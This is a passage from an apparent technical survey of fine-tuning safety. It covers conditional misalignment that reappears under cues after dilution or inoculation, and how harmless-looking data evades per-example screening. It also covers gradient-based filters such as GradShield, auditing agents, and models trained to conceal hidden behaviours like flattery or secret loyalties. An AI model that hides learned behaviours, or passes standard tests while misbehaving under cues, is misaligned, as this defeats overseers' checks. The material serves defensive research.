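| Remedy | Model | Standard questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution, 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
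| Dilution, 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| Dilution, 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| Dilution, 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |
| 10,000 good examples afterwards | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41 |
| Stating an educational purpose | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1 |

GPT-4o almost never misbehaved on the standard questions, even when only one in ten of its training examples was good. When the questions included a cue, it misbehaved more often on average as the share of insecure code rose, but on some questions the rate peaked at a middling share and then fell. A provider therefore cannot assume that a file with less bad data is safer on every question.

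In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) found the same pattern in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on bad security, legal or medical advice. Without any remedy, 34 to 38% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. Mixing in generic safe examples cut this to between 1.9% and 5.6%. But when the researchers began each question with a sentence in which the user mentioned a situation from the same field as the bad advice, the rates rose to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine. Sentences about everyday matters had far less effect, with rates of 1.1%, 1.7% and 11.7%.

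Mai and Kaczér set aside every prompt that could be read as a request for medical advice, because the model had learned to answer such requests badly and a medical sentence in front of a question could make it look like one. The remaining prompts still produced misaligned answers at rates of 17.0%, 35.9% and 52.4%.

Their explanation is that the model learns a spurious correlation. In the mixed training data, every prompt about security comes with a bad answer, and the safe examples never mention security. The topic alone predicts which kind of answer comes next, so the model learns to respond to the topic rather than the request. Generic safe data cannot correct this because it never pairs the topic with a good answer. When Mai and Kaczér added context sentences from the customer's own file to half of the safe examples, the cued rates fell to between 2.6% and 12.8%, which is good evidence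 for the explanation.

### Good data afterwards

The second remedy most resembles what a provider would do after a report of misuse. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. The rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, under the coding-style prompt.

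The bad answers that remain are rare. A rate of 0.41% is about ten of 2,400 answers (three training runs, eight questions and 100 answers to each), compared with roughly one without the cue. In the checkpoint the paper examines most closely, the bad answers came from only two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no bad answers, and similar patterns in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 make chance an unlikely explanation. But a provider could reasonably consider a fall to 0.41% a large success, and this result is much weaker evidence of hidden misbehaviour than the dilution results.

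Dubiński and colleagues cite earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on Anthropic's models. In that work, safety training on chat conversations removed the misalignment from chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which a model carries out tasks instead of just answering. The two kinds of test differed in how the model was used, which is a bigger difference than one odd prompt.

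A quick repair may also succeed for a superficial reason. In Rao and colleagues' first experiments, training on 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to fix a misaligned model and protect it from further training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and further training on bad advice made the repaired model misaligned again. They tested one model, mostly on one subject, so the finding is only a reason to check repairs for such differences.

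### Prompts that excuse the bad data

The third remedy leaves the bad answers in place and changes the prompts. In inoculation prompting, the trainer adds an instruction to behave badly to every training example, then removes it after training. Because the instruction calls for the bad answers, the model can learn them with less change to how it behaves when the instruction is absent. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found that this worked well in a 32-billion-parameter model and less well in a 7-billion-parameter one.

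A model that behaves well in tests can misbehave again when the instruction used during its training returns. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated Qwen2.5-7B while training it on five sets of harmful advice. On average, the models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction restored. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a smaller rise, from 0.21 to between 0.38 and 0.51, under cues that only resembled the training prompt.

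Some of this misbehavior is obedience, because the models were instructed to act maliciously. Dubiński and colleagues therefore tried innocent instructions too. GPT-4.1 models inoculated during training on insecure code also misbehaved when instructed in the system prompt to be honest or to seek the truth. The same prompts did not cause misbehavior in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code.

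The triggers were hard to predict. In one experiment, the training data could lead GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler's name as its own in 31% of answers. Inoculation largely suppressed this in nine of ten training runs, but those nine models gave the name nearly every time when the inoculation instruction was put back in the prompt. Some instructions with the opposite meaning, or with only a few words in common, also revived the persona. One of these had no effect on some models but revived the persona 90% of the time in others, although the models differed only in their random starting points. With a differently worded inoculation, only the instruction itself and close paraphrases of it triggered the persona.

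After some kinds of training, the original instruction triggered less misalignment. When GPT-4.1 learned from wrong answers it had written itself, the instruction triggered misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when the wrong answers came from another model. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind each wrong answer lowered the rate to 3.1%, from 18.4% in a comparable earlier run. Anthropic's training uses both self-written answers and reasoning, which may help explain why MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in that training by 75 to 90%.

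Dubiński and colleagues note that these remedies often eliminate misalignment on ordinary prompts and also reduce it when a cue is present, so they do not conclude that providers should give up on them. Mai and Kaczér's figures support this for dilution with generic safe data. Without dilution, the misalignment rates on cued prompts were 63.4%, 69.5% and 75.3%. Dilution removed most of the problem for security and a good deal less for medicine. The danger is that a provider could treat the standard test score as a measure of all the remaining misalignment.

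### Does restored refusal depend on the prompt too?

These experiments tested different behaviour, with different prompts, from those in which a few safety examples restored refusal completely, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Zhang et al. and Guo et al. counted how often a repaired model answered plainly harmful requests from standard lists. Dubiński et al. counted bad answers to harmless questions, and found most of them when a prompt resembled the training data. Refusal may also be easier to restore because a model seems to use the same mechanism to refuse requests on many subjects.

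It is largely unknown whether a repaired model's refusals hold only under some conditions, although Zhang and colleagues have tested part of this question. In one experiment, they trained a model so that it was much more likely to give harmful answers when a planted trigger was present. They then repaired it with a single safety example and measured its harmful-response rate with and without the trigger.

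| Model | Damaged, no trigger | Damaged, trigger | Repaired, no trigger | Repaired, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 92.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.5 | 82.4 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 | 92.7 | 9.1 | 10.6 |

The remaining gaps are small, at about nine answers for Mistral and five for Qwen on a list of 330 requests. These results are evidence that a repair does more than hide the loss of refusal. But they cover only one artificial trigger, and a customer's data contains many natural ones, such as a subject, a document format or a way of addressing the model.

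A fuller test would start with a model that has lost its refusals through benign fine-tuning and repair it with a few safety examples. Testers would send it each harmful request in three versions: plain, in a setting like that of the customer's data, and in an unrelated setting of similar length. They would send the same requests to the original model, because an unusual setting can weaken refusal even without fine-tuning. Suppose the original model answers 1% of the plain requests and 3% of those in the customer's setting, while the repaired model answers 1% and 15%. The customer's setting adds two points for the original model and 14 for the repaired one, so the repair failed to remove 12 points. If the setting added the same amount for both models, the repair would have passed. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) already uses a simple version of this design for inoculated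 models, testing each one with and without its training instruction.

Such a test should also look for new harm, because training on good data can make a model worse in specific areas. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), training on well-behaved examples from one domain increased misalignment mainly on test questions from the paired domain. In one case, safety training raised Llama-3.2-3B's misalignment rate on privacy questions to 13%. A provider that tests only the domain it repaired could miss this.

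### How common emergent misalignment is

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* argues that emergent misalignment is avoidable. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned than their copies in both training runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others were significantly more misaligned in only one run. Across the 12 models and GPT-4o, misalignment was more severe in larger models (a correlation of 0.67), but that figure depends heavily on a few very large models.

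Misalignment also tended to appear late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided a significant difference in alignment while the model kept at least 90% of what it had learned. The model kept an average of 93% across all seven. Schreiber and Goldstein had no intermediate versions of GPT-4o to choose from, so they lowered the learning rate to about 3% of the default. This shrank the alignment gap between the insecure and secure versions by 76.5% and preserved 97.7% of task performance. A provider could stop early or lower the learning rate because it runs the training itself.

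This is a serious objection to treating emergent misalignment as an inevitable result of bad data, but it is less reassuring about conditional misalignment. The count of two in 12 comes from standard prompts, and a model that shows no significant difference on those may still misbehave when cued. The result also depends on the kind of data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, every one became misaligned, and stopping training early never prevented this without losing more than a tenth of the training progress. Similarly, insecure code barely affected Mai and Kaczér's small Qwen model, but bad advice affected it strongly.

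Schreiber and Goldstein also tested two early-stopped models under hostile or code-related system prompts. Under one hostile prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the copy trained on secure code and 74% for the fully trained version, so stopping early seems to have prevented most of the damage in that case. Under several such prompts, Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time, compared with 21 to 27% for the secure copy. That was close to the fully trained version's 52 to 53%, so stopping early had mostly hidden the problem in that model.

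### What a fixed test set can certify

A provider that tests every repaired model with the same list of questions can miss bad answers that appear when a prompt contains a cue, because a list without cues measures only the rate of bad answers without one. The overall rate in use also depends on the rate with a cue and on the share of the customer's prompts that contain one. Suppose a model gives no bad answers without a cue and bad answers to 22.3% of prompts with one, the figure for GPT-4o with 20% insecure code. The overall rate is then 0.2% if 1% of the customer's prompts contain a cue, and 20% if 90% do.

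The second case may be closer to normal use, because customers usually train a model on examples that resemble the prompts they expect. For example, a firm that trains a coding assistant will mostly send it code. The 22.3% rate comes from questions that are unusually likely to elicit misalignment, so actual traffic should produce lower rates. But that traffic would still contain far more cues than a general test.

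Testing more requests of the same kind helps only a little. If a model gives no harmful answers to 330 requests, a tester can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful answers to similar requests is at most about 0.9%, but this limit doesn't apply to requests in a different setting. Even with the right cue, a tester would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of catching at least one bad answer at the 0.41% rate that remained after 10,000 good examples.

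Passing a fixed list of test prompts can support the claim that a reported problem no longer occurs on those prompts. It cannot show that the provider has stopped fine-tuning from causing similar problems, so a certificate should state which prompts and settings the test covered. Adding a few coding prompts to the list would help catch problems caused by another training file of insecure code, but would do little to catch those caused by a file of medical advice. Mai and Kaczér warn that, even with their own remedy, a low rate of misbehavior under the cues they tried does not show that a model is safe.

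The provider has the customer's file and can build tests from it, but the wording of the training prompts is an imperfect guide to which prompts will make the model misbehave. Kwon and colleagues compared two measures for predicting how strongly a prompt would bring back suppressed behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B. The prompt's similarity in wording and meaning to the inoculation instruction had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the rate of misaligned answers. Similarity between the model's internal activations under the test prompt and during training had a correlation of 0.89. When the suppressed behaviour was writing in capital letters, the text measure failed, with a correlation of −0.24, while the activation measure reached 0.90. A provider has access to these activations and could use them to choose test prompts, but Kwon and colleagues studied only two Qwen models and two behaviours, and the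 measure can rank only prompts that are already on the list of candidates.

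## Why screening the training data leaves harmful jobs undetected

Rejecting harmful training files before training began would reduce a provider's need to guess which prompts bring out bad behaviour. OpenAI and Microsoft both try to do this by screening customers' data for harmful text. This can catch openly harmful files, but some files weaken a model's refusals without containing anything harmful.

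### Judging one example at a time

Both companies seem to use an example-by-example check, which papers call pointwise. The error message that Ayala received from Microsoft counted 70 violent lines, and OpenAI's notice in *Fine-tuning blocked* blamed the number of offending examples. (The notice also gave a second possible reason, that the file tries to make the model produce forbidden output, without explaining how OpenAI judges this.)

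Formally, such a check consists of a scoring function f, a threshold τ and a limit k. The function gives each example x a score f(x), for instance the probability that the text is violent. An example that scores above τ gets a flag, and the provider rejects a file x₁, …, xₙ if

#{i : f(xᵢ) > τ} > k,

that is, if it has more than k flags. With k = 0, a single flag is enough. The function can be a list of banned words or the most capable language model available. The only restriction is that f(x) cannot depend on the other examples in the file.

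This restriction prevents a check from detecting some properties of a file. Suppose the examples in a file are identical except for a mark, A or B. Neither mark is harmful, but training damages the model if every example has the same one. A good check would reject a file of 100 examples all marked A, or all marked B, and accept a file with 50 of each.

Let a be 1 if f flags examples marked A and 0 if it doesn't, and define b the same way for B. The three files then get 100a, 100b and 50a + 50b flags. The mixed file's count is always the average of the other two, so if both uniform files exceed the limit, the mixed file does too. No choice of f, τ and k classifies all three files correctly. Adding up the scores instead of counting flags doesn't help, because the mixed file's total is still the average of the other two.

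A provider could catch the uniform files by comparing examples with each other instead of checking each one separately. But it couldn't reject every consistent file, because many customers fine-tune a model to make its answers consistent.

### Acceptable examples, unacceptable model

Screening evaluates each training example separately, but the effect of training depends on all the examples together and on the model the provider starts from. The resulting model may therefore be unacceptable even if every example is acceptable.

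The first premise is true by definition. For the second, *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of refusal after benign fine-tuning to a general rise in compliance, to which all training examples contribute by different amounts. This account fits the experiment by Guo and colleagues, in which training on the benign examples that conflicted least with safety still led to a loss of refusal.

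The starting model's influence is easier to demonstrate. School maths problems weakened refusal in only one of the seven standard models that Cao and colleagues tested, OLMo-2-13B. Results also vary by chance. Among runs with the same model and dataset but different random seeds, harmful-response rates differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, some runs weakened refusal by ten points or more and others did not, so a verdict based on the dataset alone would be wrong for some of those runs.

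Benign fine-tuning is the clearest case of screening failing to detect a harmful job. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a customer's file as a share p of harmful examples and a share 1 − p of normal ones, and allows p to be zero. When p = 0, even a perfect content filter flags nothing, but the model can still lose its refusals, so improving the filter's accuracy would not help.

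Screening can miss deliberate attacks as well as accidents. In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed on OpenAI's service that harmless-looking training data can pass such checks and still produce a harmful model.

### Why a stricter filter is not a simple answer

A provider could lower τ or k, but much legitimate work needs text that mentions harm. A translation model has to handle war reporting and threats. A classifier for violent posts must learn from violent posts, as Ayala's had to. Medical files describe overdoses and self-harm, and security files describe malware.

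Even a small error rate adds up over a file. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless examples and a customer uploads 1,000 of them. If the provider allows no flags, the chance that this harmless file passes is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Allowing up to 10 flags lets nearly 99% of such files through, but it can also let through a file with several harmful examples, and Stanford HAI reported that a handful can be enough to remove a model's refusals. The calculation assumes that errors fall at random. In practice they would cluster by subject, so a hospital's file might get hundreds of flags while a retailer's got none.

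A stricter filter also helps only if its score ranks damaging examples above ordinary ones. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that scores from OpenAI's moderation tool did not separate ordinary datasets from a harmless-looking one that badly weakens refusal. Lowering the threshold on such a score would reject more ordinary examples without singling out the damaging ones.

### Scoring examples by their effect

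The best reply to the argument is to change what f measures. GradShield, the filter that Hu and colleagues propose, scores each example by how much training on it would weaken the model's refusals, regardless of its content.

Ideally, a provider would train the model with and without an example and compare how safe the two versions are. For a file of 1,100 examples, that would take 1,101 training runs, so GradShield estimates the difference instead. It gives the model a harmful test question and measures safety as S, the model's raw score for a word that typically opens a refusal minus its raw score for a word that typically opens a compliant answer. The gradient of S, written s, is the direction in which changing the weights raises S fastest. Training on example x moves the weights by −ηg(x), where g(x) comes from the example's gradient and η is the learning rate, so S changes by about −η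 g(x)·s.

GradShield scores each training example x by the dot product g(x)·s. A positive score means that training on x makes compliance more likely. One test question is nearly enough to compute the score, because scores based on a single question had a correlation of 0.92 with the average over nine others.

The full procedure has five steps.

1. The provider trains on the whole file and tests the model. If it is safe enough, the customer receives it and no filtering takes place.
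2. If it fails, the provider scores every example, using the original safety-trained model.
3. A program sets a cut-off from the spread of the scores. If they form two distinct groups, it cuts between them. Otherwise, it cuts two standard deviations above the mean.
4. The provider removes the examples above the cut-off, retrains from the original model, and tests both safety and usefulness.
5. If the new model is unsafe, the cut-off goes down. If it is safe but not useful enough, the cut-off goes up. If no cut-off passes both tests within a fixed number of rounds, the provider rejects the job.

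Hu and colleagues tested this mostly on Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA training, using files of 1,000 ordinary examples and 100 harmful ones. They counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a harmful response. The table gives the rates in per cent for files whose ordinary examples were dialogue summaries. Llama Guard is Meta's classifier for harmful text.

| Harmful part of the file | No filter | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard | GradShield |
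|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions with harmful answers | 98 | 75 | 7 | 1 |
| Toxic conversations | 16 | 21 | 11 | 6 |
| Harmless-looking examples | 75 | 29 | 53 | 1 |

The last row matters most because neither content filter came close to GradShield there. The models' summaries were about as good as they were without a filter. GradShield also kept the rate at 5% or below with four other kinds of ordinary data, and at 1% or below on three other models.

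GradShield did less well when harmful examples made up more of the file. At 50%, the rate was 26% after one round of filtering and 1% after a second. At 90%, it was still 25% after two rounds. The claim in the paper's summary that the rate is consistently below 6% is too strong. GradShield was also not always the best defence, since adding 100 safety examples to the file with toxic conversations brought the rate for that file to zero.

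The added computing time is reasonable. A file that passes the first test needs no scoring, and scoring takes about as long as one pass through the data. Hu and colleagues put this at 25% extra for a job of four passes. But a job that fails the test also needs retraining, so it takes roughly nine passes in all instead of four.

### Does low conflict with safety protect refusal?

GradShield succeeded by removing examples whose gradients work against refusal. But in an experiment by Guo and colleagues, training on the benign examples that conflicted least with refusal still left harmful-response rates above 50%. The two studies used different data, scores and training, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other.

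The most important difference between Hu and colleagues' study and Guo and colleagues' is the data. The ordinary examples in Hu and colleagues' files did almost no damage by themselves. A model trained only on benign data kept a harmfulness score near 1, the lowest on a five-point scale. Nearly all the damage came from a separate harmful group, which is the easiest case for a filter. Guo and colleagues had no harmful group to remove. They drew their examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions. When Cao and colleagues trained their seven standard models on Alpaca with LoRA, refusal weakened in all 21 runs.

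Hu and colleagues also scored some Alpaca examples, which generally ranked below the harmful sets. These lower scores are compatible with the damage that Alpaca does, because small effects add up. Roughly, 1,600 examples with a score of 1 push the model as far towards compliance as 100 examples with a score of 16. A cut-off easily finds the 100 examples but misses the 1,600, because none of them stands out.

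The scores also differ. One of the two measures that Guo and colleagues used compares the direction of an example's gradient with that of harmful training data and ignores the gradient's length. GradShield's dot product takes length into account and uses the wording of a refusal as its reference, so an example can rank low on one score and high on the other.

Finally, Guo and colleagues trained all the weights in this experiment, while Hu and colleagues used LoRA. LoRA did far less damage in their other tests with 100 examples, and nobody has reported running the low-conflict experiment with LoRA. Some of the damage may therefore come from training all the weights rather than from a weakness in the filter.

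Forceful training also makes GradShield's estimate less accurate. Consider two training steps, on examples with gradients g₁ and g₂. The change in S is

−η s·(g₁ + g₂) + η²(s·H₂g₁ + g₁ᵀKg₂ + …),

where H₂ describes how g₂ changes as the weights move, K does the same for s, and the dots stand for terms that involve only one of the examples. The first part is a sum of separate scores. The second contains terms that depend on both examples, and no score for a single example can include them. Each is tiny when η is small, but a file of 1,100 examples has about 604,000 pairs. Hu and colleagues' own theorem has an error term that grows with the number of training steps, and it averages over the weights that the model passes through. The practical score uses only the starting weights.

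Springer and colleagues criticise gradient filters because scores taken at the start of training can miss damage that develops later. GradShield is well suited to training that points towards the sensitive directions from the start, but in their theorem training only curves towards those directions later. The theorem rests on strong assumptions, so it explains how the filter could fail but doesn't show that it does.

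The two results therefore do not conflict. GradShield can find a minority of damaging examples in an otherwise harmless file. Guo and colleagues showed that choosing the least harmful-looking examples from a benign dataset does not make training safe, at least when training changes all the weights.

### Filters on data with no harmful group

Filtering by effect can still help when no example looks harmful, though the gains so far are smaller. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public training set, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers. This took about an hour on eight high-end processors, partly because they computed gradients for only the last four blocks of the network. Removing the 20% of examples that matched most closely cut the success rate of one kind of adversarial prompt by up to 22% compared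 with training on the full set. This filter worked better than a language model that judged the examples by their content, and it largely preserved the trained model's abilities.

The filter is useful for a provider's own training data, but less attractive for a customer with 500 carefully written examples, who would lose 100 of them. The removed data included ordinary material such as failed tool calls, arithmetic word problems and direct coding tasks, which may be what a customer wants the model to learn. The test also used adversarial prompts, so it did not measure how much the filter would help with plain harmful requests.

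Reddy and colleagues also tried to separate insecure code from closely matched secure code. In a fine-tuned Mistral model, a random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model, the figure was only 60.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores relied on harmful answers from models that were already misaligned, and a provider screening a new file would not have those answers.

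An example's risk score also depends on the model used to compute it. *DataShield* (2026), a different filter from Zhang and Zhou's of the same name, addresses the concern that an example with a low risk score for one model may still weaken another. A provider knows which model it is about to train, so it can rescore the file for each model. But the model used for scoring must still be safe. When Hu and colleagues used a model already trained on harmful data, GradShield stopped separating good examples from bad.

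Hu and colleagues do not report testing GradShield on a wholly benign file that weakens refusal. If the scores formed a single bell curve, the first cut-off would remove only about 2% of the examples. If the rest still did damage, further rounds would remove more until the finished model passed its test or the provider rejected an honest customer's job. The provider would be relying on that test to detect the damage. Hu and colleagues assume that the test is accurate and explicitly exclude attacks designed to evade it.

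## What testing the finished model and monitoring its use can catch

GradShield tests the finished model to decide whether a file needs filtering, while OpenAI and Microsoft test it to decide whether the customer gets the model. A test that uses a standard list of harmful questions can miss a model that answers such questions only when they resemble its training data. A customer who removed refusals on purpose would want a model like that because it passes the test.

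Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, fine-tuned eight models on OpenAI's service with methods from published research. Some looked fairly safe when tested with ordinary harmful questions but were badly misaligned when the questions took the form their training had prepared them for.

### An auditor that designs its own tests

Egler and colleagues propose a whole-job check by an auditing agent, a language model that works in turns and picks a software tool at each one. The agent has access to the customer's dataset, the model from before training and the model from after it. An audit might go like this:

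1. The agent reads examples from the dataset. It can also have a smaller model summarise the whole file in chunks, so that a few odd examples among thousands do not escape it.
2. It forms a hypothesis about what the training teaches and under what conditions the lesson applies.
3. It puts the same questions to both models. If only the fine-tuned model gives a harmful answer, the training is the likely cause.
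4. It runs a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either as written or adapted to match the training data.
5. It writes up its evidence and gives a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider flags every job that scores at or above a chosen threshold.

The researchers tried this on their eight harmful models and on five benign ones, all fine-tuned from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The benign datasets were two public sets of general instructions and answers, one set on proteins and disease, one in Kashmiri, and one of insecure code written for teaching. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the harmful datasets, but it flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer, one of the benign datasets.

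The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, with no special training. It audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones per set. The table shows the detection rate, in per cent, at three false positive rates. "Questions" means questioning both models.

| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
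| Questions only | 0 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Dataset only | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Dataset and questions | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| Dataset, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9 | 35.6 | 58.8 |
| Dataset, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| Dataset, questions, summaries | 41.9 | 43.7 | 51.1 |
| Dataset, questions, adapted benchmark, summaries | 0 | 4.2 | 59.5 |
| The same, plus running code | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

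With every tool available, the auditor detected 56.2% of harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate, nearly three times as many as the standard benchmark alone. It caught each of the eight methods at least some of the time, but did worst on a dataset with no visible sign of its purpose. In many cases it could also explain what the training was for, which gives a human reviewer something specific to check.

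### Why more tools did not always help

Adding a tool sometimes made detection worse. Reading the dataset alone caught 18.1% of harmful jobs with no false positives, but also questioning the models lowered the share caught to 5.6%.

One reason is that a better-equipped auditor also finds more fault with benign models, often rightly. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very usefully. Training on Alpaca, one of the instruction sets, is known to weaken refusal. In these cases the auditor had found a real fault in the model and erred only in suspecting the customer, so a provider might do better to repair the model than to reject the job. Other high scores were less justified, such as the protein model's, which arose because the auditor mistook the training data for false medical information. Egler and colleagues concede that a strong enough auditor can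 get harmful answers out of a benign model.

The other reason is the threshold. With every tool, 90 of the 160 audits of harmful models scored 9 or more, and so did one of the 100 audits of benign models. Raising the threshold above 9 to avoid that one false alarm leaves only ten of the 90 detections, so a single audit accounts for the entire gap between detection rates of 56.2% and 6.2%.

In the last two rows of the table, letting the auditor run code did not improve its overall ranking of jobs, since AUROC was 0.811 with or without the code tool. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Detection rose from 4.2% to 56.2%, probably because the scores of a few benign audits near the top changed. The smaller set of tools, with just the dataset, questions and adapted benchmark, had the highest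 AUROC, 0.865, and a provider could reasonably prefer it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, found that extra tools do not always help an auditor, even when false alarms are not the problem. They built 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit to it. An agent with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Adding a tool that steered the model's activations towards honesty cut this to 22.3%. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised it to 58.0%. Sheshadri and colleagues write that a tool that surfaces good evidence may not help the agent because the agent uses it too little, cannot tell signal from noise, or fails to turn the evidence into a hypothesis.

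Repeating the audit helped more reliably than adding tools. Egler and colleagues had ten agents audit each job using only the dataset and questions. An eleventh agent received their reports, investigated further and set the final score. This method detected 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools.

A single audit of this kind costs about $1, which the researchers put at under 1% of the cost of their training jobs, which averaged $120. The share is larger for small customers. The job in OpenAI's launch example cost $2.40, so one audit would add about 40% to the price, and eleven would cost several times as much as the training.

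### How far to trust a 1% false positive rate

One false alarm in 100 audits gives only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. Even if all 100 audits were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03% to 5.4%. They were not independent, because they covered only five models. If the auditor flags some honest customers' data nearly every time, those customers could make up as much as 45% of all honest customers, and a sample of five would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.55⁵).

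The researchers deliberately included hard cases among the five benign sets, so ordinary customers may cause fewer false alarms. But they report the best of nine sets of tools, with a threshold chosen on the same audits, which slightly inflates the result.

OpenAI's own tests have given false alarms too. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on its developer forum, a customer reported that a dataset which had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one with the same settings. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this happening again.

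### When harmful jobs are rare

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but its effect depends on how many jobs are harmful. Let π be the share of harmful jobs, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

If 10 of 10,000 jobs are harmful (π = 0.001), the auditor catches about 6 of them at a detection rate of 56.2%. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 honest jobs, so only about 5% of its flags are correct.

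The answer is sensitive to the false positive rate, f, which the experiment estimates least precisely. If the true rate were 5.4%, the auditor would flag about 540 honest jobs, and 1% of flags would be correct. If it were 0.1%, the auditor would flag 10 honest jobs, and 36% of flags would be correct. The share would also be 36% at the original false positive rate of 1% if harmful jobs were ten times as common. The ten-report version has the same problem even though it had no false positives in its test, because zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

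A provider therefore cannot treat a flag as proof of misuse, but it can hold the job until a person reviews it. At an hour each, the roughly 106 flags would take one reviewer just under three weeks, which is manageable. However, the reviewer must stay alert even though about 19 of every 20 flagged jobs are legitimate.

### Repeated attempts

A customer whose job fails can submit another. Each harmful job has a chance of 1 − 0.562 = 0.438 of passing. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of four passes is

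1 − 0.562⁴ ≈ 0.90.

Failed attempts may cost an attacker little. Microsoft, for example, does not charge for a fine-tuning job that its data screen rejects. This is fair to honest customers, but it gives attackers one less reason to stop trying.

The 90% figure is too high for someone who keeps using the same method, because the detection rate is an average over eight methods, some much easier to catch than others. If the auditor always caught four of the methods and never caught the other four, repeating a method would not help, and the chance of success would stay at one half. Switching methods after each flag would raise that chance again.

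A provider can also count flags across a customer's jobs. Under the same assumption of independence, the auditor has about a 77% chance of flagging at least two of four harmful jobs, and about a 0.06% chance of flagging at least two of four honest ones. Among 10,000 customers with four jobs each, 10 of them malicious, about 8 malicious and 6 honest customers would collect two or more flags. More than half of these flagged customers would be malicious, whereas only 5% of single flags would be correct. In practice, the share would be lower, because an honest firm with medical data submits similar files each time and may set off the same false alarm.

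Closing an account at the first flag would cut the chance of obtaining a harmful model to 44%, because a flag on the first job would end the attempt. But it would also ban about 100 honest customers to stop 6 others, so a ban makes sense only after a person has confirmed the flag. The provider can then audit the account's earlier jobs again and withdraw any harmful model it missed, because it still hosts them all. A ban is less effective if the customer can easily open another account, which is now hard to do on OpenAI's fine-tuning platform because it no longer accepts new users.

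### Auditing methods since 2025

Several teams have since looked for stronger evidence than an agent can get from reading and asking. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known planted behaviour. They then trained a single adapter that makes any of these versions describe its planted behaviour. A provider could attach the same adapter to a customer's model and ask what the model has learned, without looking at the customer's data.

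Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on nine models that had covertly lost their refusals. A program condensed each model's answers into five guesses. On average, one of the five was right in 57.8% of runs, and seven of the nine models produced a right guess at least once. The result is impressive because the adapter had not been trained on models altered in this way. It is close to the 56.2% that Egler and colleagues reported, but it has no comparable false positive rate. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that false positives are common, since the adapter often makes a model with no planted behaviour report one from the training set. In a service where nearly all fine-tuning jobs are legitimate, such false alarms are a more serious problem than missed detections.

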